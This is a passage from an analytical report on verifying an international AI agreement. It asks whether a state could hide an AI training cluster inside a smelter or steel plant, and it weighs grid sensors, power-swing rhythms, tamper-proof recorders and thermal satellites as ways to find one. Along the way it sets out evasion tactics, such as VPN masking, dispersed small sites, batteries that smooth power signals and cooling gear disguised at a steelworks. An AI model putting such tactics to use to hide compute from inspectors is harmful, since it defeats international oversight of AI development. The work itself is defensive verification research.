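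The head of Tehran Province's electricity distribution company gave a lower estimate of 427,000 machines and 1,400 MW, according to WANA's *Iran ranks fourth in global cryptocurrency mining*. The 600 MW difference would supply six of the 100 MW halls. Seizures might explain some of the difference, but Odoğlu's *İran polisi* (2026) reports that Iranian police took only 7,556 machines in four months of 2026. Officials also have a reason to exaggerate, because they can blame miners for blackouts.

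The Tehran official also said that most illegal miners disguise their operations as industrial facilities to get cheaper electricity, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. Inspectors found some mines in factories and underground tunnels. A mine hidden in a factory is the closest parallel to the hall at the smelter, and transformer meters won't reveal it if the miner pays the factory's bill.

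The Iranian government has relied heavily on informers. Fortune (2021) reported that it was using them to find mining machines hidden in homes and mosques. *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (Combs, 2026) reported that it was offering rewards for tips. On December 2, 2026, the Russian news agency Prime reported that Iran's parliament had amended the law against unlicensed mining because of electricity shortages.

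### Did mining in China really stop?

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had 69.3% of the world's bitcoin mining in early 2020. That share was already falling when the government cracked down on mining in June 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021).

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) shows that reported mining in China fell to effectively zero in July and August 2021. It jumped to 22.29% of the world total in September and was still 21.11% in January 2022, second only to the United States.

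The world's bitcoin machines drew an average of 12,300 MW in 2022, according to a Cambridge estimate cited in Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026). If Chinese machines were about as efficient as the rest, the January share comes to:

0.2111 × 12,300 MW ≈ 2,600 MW

That much power would supply 26 of the 100 MW halls, in a country whose government had banned mining and controls most of the grid. But the power estimate is uncertain. For January 2024, Cambridge gave a central figure of 19,000 MW and a range of 9,100 to 44,000 MW. With the same relative uncertainty, the Chinese load would have been between about 1,200 and 6,000 MW.

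China's share is uncertain too. Miners usually join pools, which combine their computing and divide the earnings. Four pools gave Cambridge data on where their members seemed to be, based on internet addresses. But a miner can connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes the machines appear to be in another country. In the data, 3.06% of the world's mining appeared to be in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, although Cambridge knew of no significant mining in either country. Members of other pools may also be spread differently across countries.

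China's sudden return suggests that the reported zero was wrong. Cambridge's figures imply that the network's computing power rose from about 121 exahashes per second (EH/s) in August to 137 in September. One exahash is a quintillion guesses. China's reported total rose by 30 EH/s, almost twice the increase for the whole network. Unless miners elsewhere shut down many machines that month, about half of the computing that reappeared in China was already running in August but was attributed to other countries.

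Cambridge doubts that miners could have built so many hidden sites in a month. It thinks it more likely that many kept mining behind foreign addresses after the ban, then switched to Chinese ones for a faster connection once they felt safe enough. Some probably still used foreign addresses in January, so the 21% may be too low.

The miners also kept their sites small. Cambridge mentions scattered operations and off-grid electricity. An industry insider quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* said miners spread out their locations. The 2,600 MW is therefore good evidence that many small loads can survive a national ban, but weak evidence that a single 100 MW hall could.

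More recent data don't establish how much mining remains in China. In a 2024 survey described by the Congressional Research Service, China was not among the top five countries by power use, but the respondents represented about 48% of the network's computing power, and people mining illegally had little reason to answer.

### How a lawsuit stopped the American survey

Mining is legal in most of the United States, but officials still have trouble measuring it. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) identified 137 mines. The agency found them through news articles, trade publications, company reports and letters from miners to members of Congress, rather than by searching electricity records. Its total of 10,275 MW covers only the 101 mines whose capacity the agency knew, which average about 102 MW each.

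The agency estimated that American bitcoin mines used between 25 and 91 TWh in 2023. The 66 TWh difference would supply 75 of the 100-MW halls for a year.

Electricity data were more useful once the agency knew which sites to check. It first learned from press articles and company reports that miners were operating at five small power plants. At those plants, generation and the share of electricity used on site both rose sharply from 2021.

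In early 2024, the EIA tried to require 82 mining companies (Rowe, 2024) to answer a survey, using an emergency procedure that skipped the usual public comments. The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group sued on February 22, the day before the first answers were due, according to Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024). A federal judge blocked the survey on February 23.

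The judge thought the agency would probably fail to justify the emergency procedure and accepted that having to disclose proprietary information could harm companies, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Texas Blockchain Council v. Department of Energy*. In a settlement on March 1, the agency agreed to destroy the answers it had received and to invite public comment before trying to survey miners again. By April 2026, it had not made another attempt.

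The settlement still let the agency demand the data through the normal procedure, but the delay would have made it impossible to meet a deadline like the ten days that Scher and colleagues allow. Countries joining an AI agreement would need to give verifiers a secure legal right to the data before the search began.

### How similar is a mine to an AI cluster?

For the average mine in each group, the table shows how many H100s the same power could run and cool, at about 2 kilowatts per chip.

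| Group of mines | Sites | Average load | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal mines found in Tehran Province | 104 | 32 kilowatts | 16 |
| Malaysian raids, 2022 to May 2026 | 3,049 | About 80 kilowatts | 40 |
| US mines with known capacity | 101 | 102 MW | 51,000 |

The Tehran average happens to match the draft treaty's 16-chip limit, so a determined utility can find loads that small. However, Tavanir's own estimate suggests it missed most of them.

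A government's cluster could be a thousand times larger than an illegal mine, and its owner could pay every bill. TNB searches for mines because they cost it money, but a utility would earn money from supplying a covert cluster. A state-owned utility might even help conceal it. Inspectors could then use the Malaysian methods only if they had their own meters or access to the site.

A training cluster's size can also make it harder to hide. Mining machines work independently, so a miner can put a dozen in a house and move them when police come near. Chips in a large training run work best close together, and a 100 MW hall can't be moved in the same way. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that training methods that need less communication between chips could let developers spread them over several sites.

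Bitcoin mining also leaves a public record that AI training does not. Miners add a block of transactions to a shared ledger each time one of them solves the puzzle. Anyone can estimate the whole network's computing power from how often new blocks appear:

Guesses per second ≈ D × 2³² / t

Here D is the puzzle's published difficulty and t is the average time between blocks in seconds. If the average time doubles from 10 to 20 minutes at the same difficulty, about half of the computing power has gone offline. A VPN can hide a machine's location, but the machine's computing power still counts toward this total.

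After China's crackdown, the Bitcoin network's total computing power fell to 57 EH/s on June 27, 2021, then recovered to 194 EH/s by December 21. Researchers could see from this that many machines had stopped, even though they didn't know exactly where. No comparable figure would show the effect of a ban on large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that training's characteristic data traffic stays on the cluster's internal network, which an operator can disconnect from the internet.

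## Could grid operators' data be used to verify an AI treaty?

A cluster without an internet connection may still draw its power from the grid, and a large training run makes that power draw rise and fall regularly. Bills and annual statistics average out these swings, but grid operators can record them with fast instruments installed mainly to prevent blackouts.

### How often do operators take readings?

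*Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), written for the US Department of Energy, compares grid instruments. Control rooms typically get a new reading from each substation every one to five seconds. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) is a grid sensor that records voltage and current many times a second with precise time stamps, so engineers can compare readings from distant substations. Waveform recorders are faster still and capture the shape of each cycle of the current.

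Readings can capture a rhythm only if there are at least two per cycle. One hertz (Hz) is one cycle per second.

| Record | Usual interval | Fastest rhythm it can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and scheduling | 5 to 15 minutes | One cycle every 10 to 30 minutes |
| Control-room readings | 1 to 5 seconds | 0.1 to 0.5 Hz |
| PMU | 30, 60 or 120 readings a second | 15 to 60 Hz in theory |
| Waveform recorder | Thousands of readings a second | Well above the grid's own 50 or 60 Hz |

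In practice, PMUs are reliable only for slow power swings, up to about 2 Hz, because their filters weaken faster ones. In October 2024, a PMU at a large cryptocurrency mine in Texas showed the load swinging by 25 megawatts (MW) at about 7.5 Hz. A waveform recorder at the same site, taking 1,200 readings a second, showed that the swing was actually 50 MW at about 23 Hz. The PMU reported 30 times a second, and at that rate a 23 Hz swing looks like one of 30 − 23 = 7 Hz. Waveform recorders avoid this error, but most save data only when a disturbance triggers them.

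### Why do thousands of chips rise and fall together?

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, 2025) uses readings from real training jobs to explain the rhythm in a training cluster's power use. In each step of training, every chip works through its share of the data at close to full power. The chips then exchange results so that they all continue from the same version of the model, and during the exchange a chip's power can fall almost to its idle level. No chip can start the next step until the exchange is over, so power use rises and falls across the whole cluster at the same time.

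Suppose each of 50,000 chips varies by 300 watts. If they vary independently, the variations mostly cancel, and the total typically changes by only about 0.07 MW. If they vary in step, it changes by 15 MW:

300 W × √50,000 ≈ 0.07 MW

300 W × 50,000 = 15 MW

Choukse and colleagues report that the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts in the largest jobs, mostly at 0.2 to 3 Hz. PMUs are well suited to measuring much of that range, while control-room readings are too slow for most of it. Serving a finished model to users does not create similar patterns, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), so the swings could help distinguish training from other computing.

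Engineers at the utility Dominion Energy have traced such a rhythm to its source. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) describes swings of 10 to 15 MW that operators noticed on a Virginia transmission line after a nearby line failed. The operators suspected an unstable grid, but PMU records showed that the swings came from one of two loads at a data center rated at 100 MW. The swings had started before the failure, which had only concentrated them on the remaining line.

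The rhythm was 0.4 Hz at the time, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds. About a year of records showed that it had been 0.7 Hz during the data center's first summer and 0.2 Hz for much of the time since, so a verifier couldn't search for one fixed frequency. The case shows that utilities can trace a data center's rhythm. It doesn't show that they can identify training, because Mishra and colleagues do not report what the computers were doing.

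The case also shows that the sensor has to be close to the source. Beyond the next large substation, the swing was spread over so many lines that the nearest power plant showed no meaningful response. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) simulated two North American grids and found that training swings could amplify the grid's own slow oscillations across a wide area. That might produce a signal far from the cluster, but it would be a poor guide to the cluster's location.

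### Would the rhythm stand out at a smelter or a steel plant?

An aluminum smelter's power use is a fairly steady background because its control systems keep the current through the pots nearly constant. The largest sudden changes include anode effects, which can raise the voltage of one pot by 20 volts or more. At 400,000 amperes, a 20-volt rise adds 8 MW, which is similar to the swing at the Virginia data center. Unlike that swing, an anode effect lasts for seconds or minutes and doesn't repeat every 2.5 seconds. An arc furnace is a much noisier background because its power can jump by tens of megawatts within a second, at irregular intervals.

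A regular rhythm can be detectable even when it is smaller than the noise around it. If the noise is random, the uncertainty in the measured size of a rhythm is roughly

σ × √(2 / N)

where σ is the typical size of the noise and N is the number of readings. A PMU that reports 30 times a second gives 1,800 readings in a minute. Because the verifier doesn't know the frequency, it has to search about 900 of them, and some will look strong by chance. To make a false alarm unlikely, the rhythm should be about five times the uncertainty.

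The table assumes that the load of a 100 MW hall swings by 12 MW, or 6 MW either side of its average, and that the load of a 10 MW cluster swings by a tenth as much. The noise figures are also assumptions.

| Host site | Noise | 100 MW hall: rhythm ÷ uncertainty | 10 MW cluster: rhythm ÷ uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smelter | 4 MW | 45 | 4.5 |
| Steel plant while melting | 20 MW | 9 | 0.9 |
| Steel plant during a pause | 1 MW | 180 | 18 |

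On these figures, one minute of data would be enough to detect the hall at either plant. The smaller cluster would be borderline at the smelter. At the steel plant, it would be undetectable during melting but clear during a pause. Ten minutes of data would triple each ratio if the rhythm stayed steady.

Real results would probably be worse. Industrial noise is often strongest at the same slow frequencies at which training's power use rises and falls, and the length of a training step can drift. Batteries and software that data centers use to protect the grid also weaken the signal, so a smooth reading doesn't rule out training at a site. Scher and Thiergart, who studied verification for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that even at known data centers, identifying what chips are doing from their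 power consumption is "likely difficult" when a well-resourced state is trying to cheat.

Faults elsewhere on the grid might give a verifier another clue, because data centers often switch to batteries and backup generators when the voltage dips. In July 2024, a routine transmission fault in Northern Virginia caused data centers at 25 to 30 substations to drop 1,500 MW of load at once, according to Mishra and colleagues. Computing equipment also tends to cut out when voltage falls to 50–70% of normal, depending on how long the dip lasts, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted* (2026). If a smelter's load fell by 100 MW after a dip while its potlines kept running, inspectors would want to know what had switched off. But a dip can also trip a smelter's own equipment, and deep dips at any one site are rare.

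### Can software separate a cluster from a factory?

Load disaggregation means separating one device's electricity use from a combined reading. Liu, Wang and Ma (2024), in *Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring in Smart Grids*, write the problem as a sum, here in simplified notation:

x(t) = Σ sᵢ(t) × yᵢ(t) + ε(t)

The meter reading at time t is x = Σ sᵢyᵢ + ε, where yᵢ is the power device i draws when it is on, sᵢ is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off, and ε is noise. Only x is measured, so the software has to estimate the rest. Many combinations of devices add up to the same total, so the software also needs information about how each kind of device behaves.

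Researchers have mostly studied homes, where a kettle or refrigerator switches on and off many times a week. Liu and colleagues found that public data from industry were "extremely limited". The existing industrial tests involve machines far smaller than a potline:

- Gebbe, whose tests on two factory machines came up earlier, also developed a method for rectifiers, which convert alternating current to direct current. Simple rectifiers draw current in sharp peaks that software can cut out of the combined waveform. In simulations, this recovered their power use with at least 95% accuracy.
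- *SEDR-Seq2P* (2026) used one reading a second from a factory with eight monitored machines, including fans, mills and pelletizers. The researchers trained their software on about 100 days of data and tested it on one day.
- *Real Time NILM Based Power Monitoring of Identical Induction Motors* (2026) tried to separate motors like those in textile cutting machines, which are hard to tell apart because their electrical patterns are so similar.

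None of these tests involved a computing cluster inside a larger plant. Gebbe's method for rectifiers probably wouldn't work on a cluster, because server power supplies contain circuits that smooth out the sharp peaks. In the eight-machine test, the software could learn from a separate meter on each machine. A verifier would have no such readings from a covert cluster, but it could add a declared data center's readings to a smelter's and test whether the software detected the data center. Researchers could run this inexpensive experiment before any treaty existed.

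*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test with AI loads. It used control-room data from a simulated grid in which three data centers of 200 to 250 MW shared one training job. Software took one reading a second from each site and calculated what share of the variation in load followed a single common pattern. With three sites, that share ranges from one third if their loads vary independently to 1 if they move exactly together.

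The software detected 5 of the 13 episodes in which the sites moved together. It raised an alarm in 52% of the short stretches of data that were synchronized and in 20.8% of the normal ones. Because normal stretches were far more common, this produced roughly 53 correct alarms and 139 false ones. The researchers labeled the episodes using correlations in the same readings, which made this test easier than a search for a hidden job.

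The method may still be useful if a developer spreads training over several sites, as Koopmanschap and Barten fear. Electricity use at two factories has no ordinary reason to rise and fall together every few seconds, so a shared rhythm would be more suspicious than a rhythm at one site alone. But readings once a second are too slow to capture much of the signal, so PMU data would be better for this search.

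### What has NERC asked utilities to collect?

NERC, the North American reliability organization, wants faster data for its own reasons. According to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), NERC issued its May 4 alert after large customers suddenly cut their load or caused significant oscillations within seconds, too fast for operators to react.

The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), contains seven recommended actions. It calls for utilities to collect each computing site's minimum and maximum load, how quickly that load can change, the share used by computing equipment, and details of backup power and on-site generation. It also calls for them to find out what the site is used for, such as AI training, serving AI models to users or cryptocurrency mining. If a site has several uses,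 the answer may include a percentage for each.

Those answers would resemble a treaty declaration. A verifier could compare a site's declared use with its electrical pattern, and could ask for an explanation if a data center reported no training but had a strong 0.4 Hz rhythm. NERC also wants utilities to study a site again when its use changes, for example from mining to AI training.

NERC recommends that computing sites have recorders that run continuously at lower resolution and switch to higher resolution during disturbances. Some grid operators would need similar equipment to enforce the proposed limits on power swings that Chatterjee and colleagues list. A proposed limit in Texas, for example, would bar a load from repeatedly changing by more than 10 MW within five seconds. The 100 MW hall's assumed 12 MW swing would break that limit if it were applied to a smelter.

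The alert has two weaknesses for treaty verification. Utilities had to tell NERC by August 3 how they were responding, but they face no penalty for ignoring the recommendations. A treaty verifier also needs to know which site a reading came from, but NERC combines the answers and removes names before reporting to federal regulators, and its confidentiality rules protect sensitive details.

Identifying the right sites is another problem, since utilities would send these questions only to customers they know to be running computers. A draft rule mentioned in the alert might help by requiring registration of any load of 20 MW or more, connected at 60 kilovolts, that contains more than 1 MW of computing equipment. Read literally, the rule would cover a smelter with a hidden data hall, so the owner would have to register the hall or break a domestic rule as well as the treaty. NERC's proposed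 standards set a less strict threshold of 50 MW.

### Sensors outside the utility's control

A foreign verifier might prefer sensors that the suspect's utility doesn't own. FNET/GridEye, a research network run by the University of Tennessee and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, uses recorders that plug into ordinary wall outlets and report the grid's frequency about ten times a second. All generators on a connected grid turn in step, so the frequency is almost the same everywhere. It rises when supply exceeds demand.

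Large changes in load are therefore visible far away. Ting Labs, which collects data from 1.4 million household sensors, describes a later fault in Northern Virginia that caused data centers to drop about 3,000 MW of load. Its sensors recorded the effect thousands of miles away, and the grid frequency took nearly ten minutes to recover fully.

A covert cluster's rhythm would be much fainter. On a grid that large, losing 3,000 MW of load raises the frequency by roughly 0.1 Hz. A 12 MW swing is 250 times smaller, so it would change the frequency by at most about 0.0004 Hz, compared with ordinary fluctuations of around 0.02 Hz. Even if averaging over a long period revealed the rhythm, a frequency reading would give little indication of where it came from. Voltage is more local, so a voltage sensor in a town next to the smelter would have a better chance of detecting the cluster.

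Household sensors have also led to a dispute over whether data centers cause harmonics, extra frequencies that distort the current's normally smooth wave. Data Center Dynamics' *AI data centers causing distortions in US power grid* describes a Bloomberg analysis of readings from Whisker Labs, which developed the Ting sensors. The analysis found that more than three-quarters of the most distorted readings in the United States were within 50 miles of significant data-center activity.

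The Chicago utility ComEd objects that the sensors measure conditions inside homes, not on the grid. It also complains that Whisker Labs won't share its method or original data, according to CBS News' *Illinois ComEd customers may be paying for electrical waste, company says*. ComEd says its own measurements contradict Whisker Labs', but it refused to give them to Bloomberg, CleanTechnica reports. Whisker Labs head Bob Marshall told CBS that the distortion came from the grid but he could not say what caused it.

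The published figures are weak evidence that data centers distort power. In the average county, 1.7% of sensors had at least one monthly reading above the 8% distortion limit. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's densest groups of data centers, the rate was four times higher but still only about 7%. Marshall puts the share of Chicago homes with distorted power at 40%. If the Loudoun and Chicago figures measure the same thing, something other than data centers must explain much of the difference.

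The dispute hardly matters to a verifier. A circle with a 50-mile radius is larger than Connecticut, so a finding at that scale can't identify a building. A smelter's rectifiers also produce harmonics, so distorted power in a nearby town would be normal whether or not the smelter contained AI chips.

### What could a treaty borrow from nuclear test monitoring?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has a worldwide network for detecting explosions. The plan calls for 50 primary seismic stations that send data continuously to a center in Vienna and 120 auxiliary stations that supply data on request. The host countries usually run the stations, but the instruments add digital signatures to their data, and every member state can examine the results. The network works even though the treaty has never entered into force.

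The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty recorded all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, although North Korea has not signed the treaty. Seismic waves cross borders, so stations in other countries can detect them. A training cluster's electrical rhythm fades within a few substations, so a verifier can't measure it from abroad. A network for monitoring electricity use would therefore need sensors inside the suspected country and the consent of its government.

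The division between continuous data and data on request would still be useful. A treaty could divide electrical records in a similar way:

| Data | Sites | When verifiers receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used each hour | All connections of 20 MW or more | Every day, after a delay |
| Strength of swings at agreed frequencies | Large sites that declare no AI chips | Every day, after a delay |
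| Original PMU and waveform records | Sites that verifiers ask about | On request, for a chosen period |

A small international agency could hold the first two sets, while the third would stay in a sealed recorder at the substation. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for ordinary grid monitoring, in which a computer at the substation analyzes the waveform and sends only a summary. At 4,800 readings a second on six channels, a recorder produces about 5 gigabytes a day. Ninety days of records would fit on one ordinary disk, but 1,000 sites would together send 5 terabytes a day if they transmitted everything.

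### Could the host country falsify the readings?

If the original records stay in the host country, its government might change them after the verifying agency asks a question. To make such changes detectable, each recorder could send the agency a cryptographic hash every hour. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one reading changes the code. The agency would learn nothing about the load from the hash, but could later use it to check that the record it received was the original.

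The recorder would also sign each file with a secret key stored in tamper-resistant hardware, as seismic stations do. A signature proves which recorder produced the file, but not that the recorder was measuring the whole site. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the wiring, seal the transformers that feed the recorder, check for other power lines into the site, and put recorders on its generators.

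Outlet-based recorders would be more useful for checking the host's data than for finding clusters. The grid's frequency varies unpredictably, and forensic laboratories already use these variations to date audio recordings that contain a faint electrical hum. A verifier could keep a frequency recorder at its embassy, if the embassy was on the same grid as the smelter, and compare its record with the host's data from the smelter. If the host replayed last month's data, the frequencies wouldn't match. The comparison wouldn't reveal a record that combined the true voltage with a false current. To detect that, the verifier would need to check the neighboring substations, because the power flows have to add up.

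### Protecting the grid and company secrets

Detailed grid data could help an attacker choose which substation to damage. To reduce this risk, the agency could identify sites by code numbers, receive no network diagrams, and get routine data a day late. Inspectors don't need live readings to find a training run that lasts for weeks. Equipment that physically allows data to flow only outward would keep anyone from using the connection to control the grid.

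The hourly figures would reveal business information. If a smelter needs 14 MWh per tonne, for example, an 800 MW load means it is making about 57 tonnes of aluminum an hour. Competitors and metal traders would like to know that, so only the agency's staff should see figures for individual sites. Other governments could receive the results of agreed tests, such as whether a site's load had risen without explanation.

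At a declared data center, the fast readings could reveal how long each training step takes and when a developer starts or stops a run. Verifiers need them less there because they can inspect the chips directly. Maksimov proposes that American data centers separately report the electricity they use for training and for serving users, which would give verifiers useful annual totals that are much less detailed than the fast readings. The fast readings are most valuable at smelters, steel plants and other sites whose owners claim to have no AI chips, because an honest owner there has no training run to keep secret.

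The owner could still object that the readings expose details of the factory's process. In that case, the sealed recorder could run an agreed test and report only whether it found a regular rhythm. If it did, the agency would ask for a few minutes of the original data and an explanation. If the government refused to release a record whose hash the agency already held, the agency would have grounds to request a challenge inspection.

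## What would heat, cooling equipment and construction still show?

A verifier needs a government's consent to put a recorder in its substations, but not to photograph its factories from orbit. Satellite images can often show the equipment that removes the chips' heat, and the work of installing it, even though they can't show the chips inside the building.

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and so do the fans and pumps that cool them. A 100 MW hall therefore releases about 100 MW of heat while it runs. A site with its own turbines would also release exhaust like the exhaust Gauld and colleagues measured from space.

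An aluminum smelter is different because part of its electricity ends up in the product. Separating a tonne of aluminum from its oxygen and heating it to the temperature of the pots takes about 6.3 MWh. If the smelter uses 14 MWh per tonne, that is 45% of its electricity, and the rest becomes heat.

| | Electricity | Energy that goes into the metal | Heat released on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smelter alone | 800 MW | 360 MW | 440 MW |
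| Hall of chips | 100 MW | None | 100 MW |
| Both | 900 MW | 360 MW | 540 MW |

The hall raises the site's electricity use by 12.5% but its heat by 23%, so heat is in principle the more sensitive test. However, a verifier outside the fence would struggle to measure the heat to within 23%, because most of a smelter's heat leaves with the air that rises through its roof vents.

The difference in temperature is more useful. Pots run at about 960°C and their steel shells are often above 200°C, so a natural draft is enough to cool them. Chips have to stay below roughly 90°C, and the air or water that cools them usually leaves at 30 to 60°C. Removing a lot of heat at such low temperatures takes a large flow. If the air warms by 20°C, carrying away 100 MW takes about 4,100 cubic meters of air a second. The fans and chillers therefore have to grow with the load, and most operators put them outdoors.

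### Estimating power from fans and chillers

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group turns satellite images into power estimates. Analysts first identify the type of cooling equipment. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans on top, while cooling towers have a few large fans and get rid of heat by evaporating water. Using specifications for hundreds of products, the analysts estimate each unit's capacity from the number and diameter of its fans and the space it takes up. They then calculate the power of the computing equipment:

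IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is a little more than 1, because the cooling system also removes heat from lighting and power supplies.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated the towers' total capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion. That is about 15 MW per fan and 30 MW per tower, so the 100 MW hall would need four such towers. If the hall used air-cooled chillers instead, it would need something like 50 to 85 of them. Koopmanschap and Barten rate these chillers at a few hundred tons of cooling each (a ton is 3.5 kilowatts).

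Specifications suggest the true capacity could be between half and twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, and elsewhere it gave between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. But Epoch AI tuned the model using that reference data, which makes the agreement weaker evidence of the model's accuracy. For Colossus 1 in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists gives a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW from Epoch AI's calculations, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

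Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, although each can house tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power per rack.

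These errors would matter little to a verifier who only wanted to know whether a hidden hall existed. A more serious problem is that Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and only then uses images to measure them. For example, it found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that the company was building there. Even with these sources, it estimates that its database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Few owners of the missing capacity are likely to be hiding it from a treaty.

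### How small a data center can software find?

The main public test of finding data centers by their appearance used Joshua Clymer's 2025 image classifier, which found every test site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, so the test doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 MW the classifier starts to work. Four misses are also weak evidence that it always fails on small sites, because a classifier that finds half of them would still miss all four about one time in 16.

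The results fit what is known about cooling equipment, which becomes more ordinary as a cluster gets smaller.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Heat | Usual cooling equipment | Where else it is found in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Towers on 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters, but 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
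| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of commercial buildings |

A 10 MW cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, so it produces 5 kilowatts of heat per square meter of floor, perhaps 50 times as much as an office. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a group of cooling towers on such a small building is anomalous.

The cluster's cooling equipment would not stand out at a steelworks, which already has cooling towers because its furnace walls, exhaust ducts and rolling mills need cooling water. One more fan like those in Omaha could handle the whole 10 MW cluster. The table's percentages and Clymer's test are poor guides to a factory hosting a covert cluster, because the percentages come from a survey of commercial buildings that excludes factories, and nobody had disguised the sites in the test. Scher and Thiergart warn that satellite images may not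 separate data centers from other industrial buildings, although they too think cooling may be the distinguishing feature.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that the massive chillers of a large data center are hard to hide. That is probably right for a campus in a field, but the owner of a steelworks only needs a plausible explanation for them.

Four large new cooling towers would be harder to explain at a smelter than at an arc-furnace plant, because a smelter's casting shop and rectifiers need some cooling water but its pots mostly don't. Electrical evidence, by contrast, reveals an extra load much more easily at an arc-furnace plant than at a smelter. Chip factories are harder for a verifier than either, because they can mask both the load and the cooling.

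Cooling towers also need water, about 3,500 cubic meters a day to remove 100 MW of heat by evaporation. That is roughly what 11,000 Americans use at home. A water company's records could reveal the extra use at a smelter. The increase would be easier to explain at a large steelworks, which constantly replaces the water its own towers lose.

### What can thermal satellites resolve in 2026?

Thermal images can help show whether chillers are running, which an ordinary photograph cannot. SatVu's thermal images are the sharpest on the market, with a resolution of 3.5 meters. According to UP42's catalog page *SatVu*, SatVu's satellites can return to a site every day, and each scene covers 4.5 by 3.5 km, enough for most smelters. Clouds block the view, but a verifier would have many chances to get a clear image during a training run that lasts for weeks.

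The supply of thermal images is growing. SatVu launched its second satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026, and SatNow's *SatVu Begins Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Imaging Satellite* reports that it is now in regular service. SatVu has since released the first images from a third satellite, according to SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026).

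The best-documented case is a large bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) released an image of the site that shows distinct heat patterns from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. The company says the image makes clear which parts of the site were active and which were dormant, and described this as near-real-time activity. However, *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* points out that the image probably dates from 2023, because SatVu's first satellite failed in December of that year and the company had not yet launched another.

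Rockdale shows that a thermal satellite can distinguish working equipment from idle equipment at a known computing site. The mine is a much easier target than a disguised hall because it is in the open, its purpose is publicly known, and no furnaces run beside the chillers.

Hot furnaces could obscure nearby chillers in infrared images. In daytime, HotSat records infrared light with wavelengths of about 4.3 to 5 micrometers, at which a surface at 300°C gives off roughly 90 times as much light as one at 40°C. A verifier could still pick out a chiller some distance from the furnaces, since a 3.5-meter pixel is smaller than most chillers, but one beside a hot exhaust duct would be harder to see.

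A thermal image is also a poor measure of how much power a hall uses. Suppose the 100 MW hall covers 20,000 square meters and its roof is 10°C warmer than its surroundings. The roof then radiates only about 1 MW more than it would at the temperature of its surroundings. Nearly all the remaining heat leaves in moving air or water vapor, so a well-insulated roof could look cool above a hall running at full power.

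Free images are much coarser. Friedland (2025) examined a Landsat 8 thermal image in which the QTS Atlanta 1 data center was visibly warmer than the infrastructure around it. But a 2,000-square-meter building fills only a fifth of a 100-meter Landsat pixel. If its roof were 10°C warmer than everything else in the pixel, the reading would rise by about 2°C. A dark parking lot in the sun could have the same effect.

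Taking images by day and by night would remove some of these false alarms. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center may stay within a narrow temperature range because its chips run constantly, whereas a sunlit roof cools after dark. This should help rule out warehouses, but it would work less well at a smelter, where the potlines also run day and night.

In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu tells investors that its images often show a data center starting up days or weeks before any announcement. This is marketing, and the company's clearest dated example is of an oil refinery rather than a data center. In *First light, real insight* (2026), SatVu reports imaging activity at a Cuban refinery on April 25, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil.

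### How long does construction stay visible?

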